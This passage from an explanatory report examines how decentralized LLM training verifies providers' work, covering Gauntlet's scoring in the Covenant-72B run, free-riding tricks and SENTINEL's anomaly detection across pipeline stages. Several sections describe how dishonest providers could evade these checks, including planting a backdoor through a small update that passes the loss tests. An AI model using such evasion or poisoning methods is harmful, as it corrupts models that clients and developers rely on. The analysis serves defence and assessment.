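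This design makes random replays, like those in OVIG, difficult. Besides the shared weights, a verifier would need the provider's Adam values and its store of unsent changes. Stored as 32-bit numbers, these private values would take up about 870 gigabytes, over 400 times the size of the update. The replay would occupy eight B200s for 20 minutes.

### How the verifier scores an update

The run used a scoring system called Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. They had tested it on a model with 1.2 billion weights, trained for 20,000 rounds. Gauntlet lets providers choose their own procedure, for example by processing extra data or changing their settings, and those whose updates help more earn more.

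**Does the update lower the loss?** The verifier applies a small part of the update and records how far the model's loss on random training text falls. This loss score varies widely from round to round, even for a provider that always trains the same way. The ranking within a round is more reliable, so each round the verifier picks a few providers at random (five in the 1.2-billion-weight run), ranks them by loss score, and updates their long-term ratings with OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. In a simulation, a provider that processed twice as much data soon got a higher rating than one that processed the normal amount, and the rating of a provider three rounds behind soon fell.

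Each provider must train on text assigned to it for that round. The verifier checks this by comparing the update's loss score on some of the assigned text with its score on random text, because a model usually improves more on text it has just seen. The memorization test for training logs relies on the same effect. The verifier records +1 if the model improved more on the assigned text and −1 otherwise, and keeps a running average. Someone who copies another provider's update should average about zero, because that provider trained on different text.

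The verifier also runs quick checks on a larger group of providers to see whether they are in sync. It looks for missing, late or badly formatted updates, and requests two weights from each of the model's tensors. In the smaller run, every round moved each weight up or down by the learning rate, so the average difference between the provider's weights and the verifier's, divided by the learning rate, showed roughly how many rounds the provider had missed. A result above 3 counted as a failure, and each failed check multiplied the provider's running average by 0.75.

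That count can understate how far behind a provider is. If a weight moved in the same direction every round, a provider four rounds behind would fail. If the directions were random, the movements would partly cancel, and a provider could be about 14 rounds behind before its expected result exceeded 3. A dishonest provider could also copy the requested weights from the current model and still send an old update. The 72-billion-weight run no longer moved every weight by the same amount, so the count would need recalibrating. *Covenant-72B* mentions a synchronization check but gives no new threshold.

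The verifier scores each provider by multiplying its long-term rating by its running average. It selects the highest-scoring providers and weights their updates equally. To set pay, it subtracts the lowest score from everyone's and squares the results, so a provider twice as far above the lowest score as another earns four times as much. The squaring is meant to encourage people to combine their GPUs into one strong provider instead of registering many weak ones.

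### Three providers in one round

Suppose an honest provider trains as asked and a copier submits the honest provider's update under its own name. A third provider trains on its assigned text but starts from an old model, so its update is stale. The losses below are invented.

| Provider | Loss on random text | Fall | Loss on assigned text | Fall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2.500 → 2.490 | 0.010 | 2.520 → 2.506 | 0.014 | +1 |
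| Copier | 2.500 → 2.490 | 0.010 | 2.480 → 2.471 | 0.009 | −1 |
| Stale | 2.500 → 2.496 | 0.004 | 2.510 → 2.504 | 0.006 | +1 |

The copier does as well as the honest provider on random text, so the loss score alone would not expose it. A single result on the assigned text is also weak evidence, because the copier might get +1 in the next round by chance.

Suppose the honest provider gets +1 in 80% of tests over many rounds. Its running average settles near 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while the copier's settles near 0. The stale provider also had an average of 0.6 before it fell behind, but five failed synchronization checks cut this to 0.6 × 0.75⁵, or about 0.14. If the long-term ratings are 30 for the honest provider, 30 for the copier and 20 for the stale provider, their final scores are 18, 0 and 2.8. Pay is proportional to the square of the final score, so the honest provider receives about 98%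 of it, the stale provider 2% and the copier nothing.

The copier would sometimes get something. If each new result makes up a tenth of the running average, the copier's average will typically drift about 0.2 above or below zero. At 0.2 its score would be 6, higher than the stale provider's. Providers are also selected relative to each other, so with only two places to fill, either the copier or the stale provider would get in. This is one reason to have more active providers than places.

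### What a good score proves

A provider that keeps scoring well has probably done some real training or used someone else's. The score does not show how much training the provider did or whether it followed the instructions. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report on the run, acknowledges that the system cannot measure exactly how many tokens providers process, because they send only pseudo-gradients. For the earlier model, Lidin and colleagues could only put the total between 100 and 200 billion. The 1.1 trillion tokens reported for Covenant-72B is also an estimate. Multiplying the intended batch size by the average number of selected providers gives about 1.2 trillion.

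Partial free-riding could also pass the assigned-text test. Updates are kept in cloud storage that other providers can read. A provider that copies one in time could train briefly on its own assigned text and add the result, which might be enough to turn −1 into +1. Someone with two registrations could train once on a mixture of both sets of assigned text and submit nearly the same update under both names. Both submissions could pass, because each would help more on its assigned text than on random text. The short submission window makes copying harder but doesn't hinder double registration. Lidin and colleagues don't report tests of either trick.

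Sabotage is even harder to detect. A provider could train honestly and add a small change that plants a backdoor. The loss on ordinary web text would still fall, so both loss tests would probably accept the update. Averaging across about 17 providers would dilute the change, but the attacker could repeat it every round. The Gauntlet paper's listed remaining risks include undetected malicious providers and a single harmful update that enters the average before the sender's score falls.

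Providers can also try to manipulate the score directly. In *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) designed updates that raised the sender's contribution score or lowered a chosen rival's, while trying to leave the model's quality largely intact. Both attacks worked against scoring methods for federated learning, including methods based on changes in loss or accuracy. The researchers did not test Gauntlet, which scores each update separately, so a provider has no direct way to lower a rival's loss score in the same round. A provider could still raise its own score. Gauntlet rewards an immediate fall in loss, which may not be what helps the model most in the long run. During the first half of the 1.2-billion-weight run, the loss fell faster than in a conventional comparison run, but the finished models scored about the same.

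### Cheating in practice and outside assessments

Lidin and colleagues do not report how many providers cheated in the 72-billion-parameter run. About 7.5 submissions per round, or 31%, went unused. They attribute this to failed checks, low quality and suspected copying, but do not give numbers for each. The limit of 20 updates per round must also have excluded some sound ones.

Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, a page from the network's own community, describes providers in the earlier run who copied updates and others who earned a good score and then switched off their machines. One Christmas Day, somebody disrupted the whole system by sending pseudo-gradients with enormous values, and the developers spent 48 hours fixing it. The 72-billion-weight run scaled each update relative to the median size so that no single provider could dominate the average.

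The finished model is good evidence that the providers together did a lot of useful work. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as many tokens, but it did worse on several other tests. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, called the run a meaningful success for distributed training but noted that the run used only about 160 chips, while leading models use tens or hundreds of thousands.

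Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the network's computing speed at about a 300th of a leading data centre's. The run's own figures imply a wider gap, with the network at around a 5,000th of the speed Epoch AI gives for the data centre. This estimate assumes roughly six operations per weight per token, spread over 6,190 rounds of 21 minutes, or about 91 days. Epoch AI expects trust between participants to be a solvable problem. Neither Epoch AI nor Clark audited the scoring.

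A client would also have to trust whoever runs the verifier. Bittensor sets pay by combining the scores of several verifiers, who put up deposits. But in the version of Gauntlet that Lidin and colleagues describe, the verifier with the largest deposit decides which updates count and supplies the official checkpoints. Covenant AI developed the scoring system, ran the project and had a financial interest in the network.

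That relationship ended soon after the model's release. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI left Bittensor in April, accusing Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control of a supposedly decentralized network. Covenant AI also accused Steeves of stopping the token payments to its projects, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. Steeves, a co-author of the Gauntlet paper, replied that he had no power to stop them.

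### When each provider holds only a few layers

Covenant-72B required powerful machines because every provider had to hold the whole model. Pipeline parallelism lets smaller machines take part by giving each one only a few consecutive layers, called a stage. A provider receives activations from the previous stage, runs them through its layers, and sends the results to the next stage. Gradients travel back through the stages. A provider that sends corrupted activations can spoil the work of every later stage and make honest providers there appear to be at fault.

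Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, place trusted verifier nodes between the stages. Several providers run copies of each stage on different batches, and the verifier keeps a running average of the activations they send:

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × mean of the current activations

The verifier keeps a similar average for the gradients and measures how far each provider's signal is from it in four ways: the mean absolute difference, the straight-line distance after rescaling, the share of numbers with the opposite sign, and a comparison of how the values are distributed.

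SENTINEL sets the limits from recent honest signals. It allows a multiple of the span of their middle half on either side of the median. Suppose a quarter of recent distances were below 0.9, half below 1.0 and three quarters below 1.1. The middle half spans 0.2, so with a multiplier of 1.5, the verifier would flag distances below 0.7 or above 1.3. SENTINEL adjusts the multiplier during training to keep false alarms rare, for example below 1%. Five violations lead to a ban, but the verifier removes one violation from the count after 100 clean steps. A signal more than 100 times over the limit triggers an immediate ban.

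When the verifier flags a provider, it warns later-stage verifiers not to flag their own providers. It also sends back stored average gradients in place of the affected ones, so training continues and the attacker sees nothing unusual.

### What SENTINEL catches and misses

The main tests used a model with 0.6 billion weights and 128 providers, arranged as eight copies of the model, each split into 16 stages. A quarter of the providers were malicious. The table shows the F1 score for detection (1 is perfect) and the final loss for some of the tests. Without an attack, the loss was about 3.82.

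| Attack | F1 | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations replaced by zeros | 1.00 | 3.809 | 11.761 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 0.94 | 3.841 | 7.675 |
| Noise added to activations | 0.88 | 3.830 | 3.892 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 1.00 | 3.826 | 10.157 |
| All gradient signs reversed | 0.00 | 3.893 | 3.893 |
| 1% of gradient signs reversed | 0.00 | 3.990 | 3.982 |

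SENTINEL detected the attacks that would have ruined training but missed every sign reversal in the gradients, probably because these gradients average out near zero. A number and its negative are equally far from zero, so reversing the sign hardly changes a gradient's distance from the average.

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks too small to detect do only limited harm. They prove that training still converges to a neighbourhood of a stationary point (where the average gradient is zero), and that the neighbourhood's size is proportional to the detection limit. The harm is still not negligible, since a loss of 3.82 corresponds to choosing among about 46 equally likely tokens and a loss of 3.99 to choosing among 54. The theorem also doesn't rule out a backdoor, because it concerns only convergence.

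Results were less consistent in larger tests. With several kinds of attack at once and 37.5% of providers malicious, F1 was 0.87 to 0.90 on the 0.6-billion-weight model. On a 1.2-billion-weight model, SENTINEL completely missed attackers who added noise. It caught all those who sent old activations, but about five of every eight providers it accused in that test were honest. On the largest model, with 4 billion weights and 176 providers, it found 69% of the attackers, and the final loss was about 0.05 higher than without attacks. Training also continued despite attacks in a more realistic test on 128 rented machines in different places. The researchers created all the attacks themselves, so the results don't show how real cheats would behave.

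One attacker knew the method and kept its own running average to disguise a gradual drift towards a chosen target. SENTINEL caught it every time, but the drift was strong enough to wreck an unprotected run. An attacker who aimed for less damage might stay within the limits.

The method also requires the first 1,000 steps to be free of attacks, so that the verifier can learn what is normal, and honest providers to run the first and last layers. Detection became unreliable when more than 60% of the attackers acted together. More than half the providers at every stage must also be honest. Dolatabadi and colleagues give a formula for how many malicious providers a run can tolerate if it assigns stages at random. For 95% confidence with 16 stages, the limit is about 19 of 256 providers when each stage has 16 copies. With eight copies, as in the main tests, the formula gives no guarantee. It is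 conservative, but the experiments avoided the problem by fixing the number of attackers at each stage.

SENTINEL considers the alternative of having a second provider repeat every calculation, which catches all the attacks but halves the training speed, from 12,966 to 6,483 tokens per second in its comparison. It rejects random replays because some attacks can wreck training within a few steps. SENTINEL's verifier nodes need only ordinary processors, and renting one costs about an eighth as much as renting a GPU machine for a provider.

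SENTINEL gives less protection to a client worried about skipped work. The paper tests it against disruption and treats free-riding as a separate threat. SENTINEL checks whether a signal looks normal for its stage, not whether it is the correct result for the input the provider received. It would easily catch a provider that sends zeros, but a provider that saves money by computing in lower precision would send almost the right numbers, and the difference would probably be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between batches.
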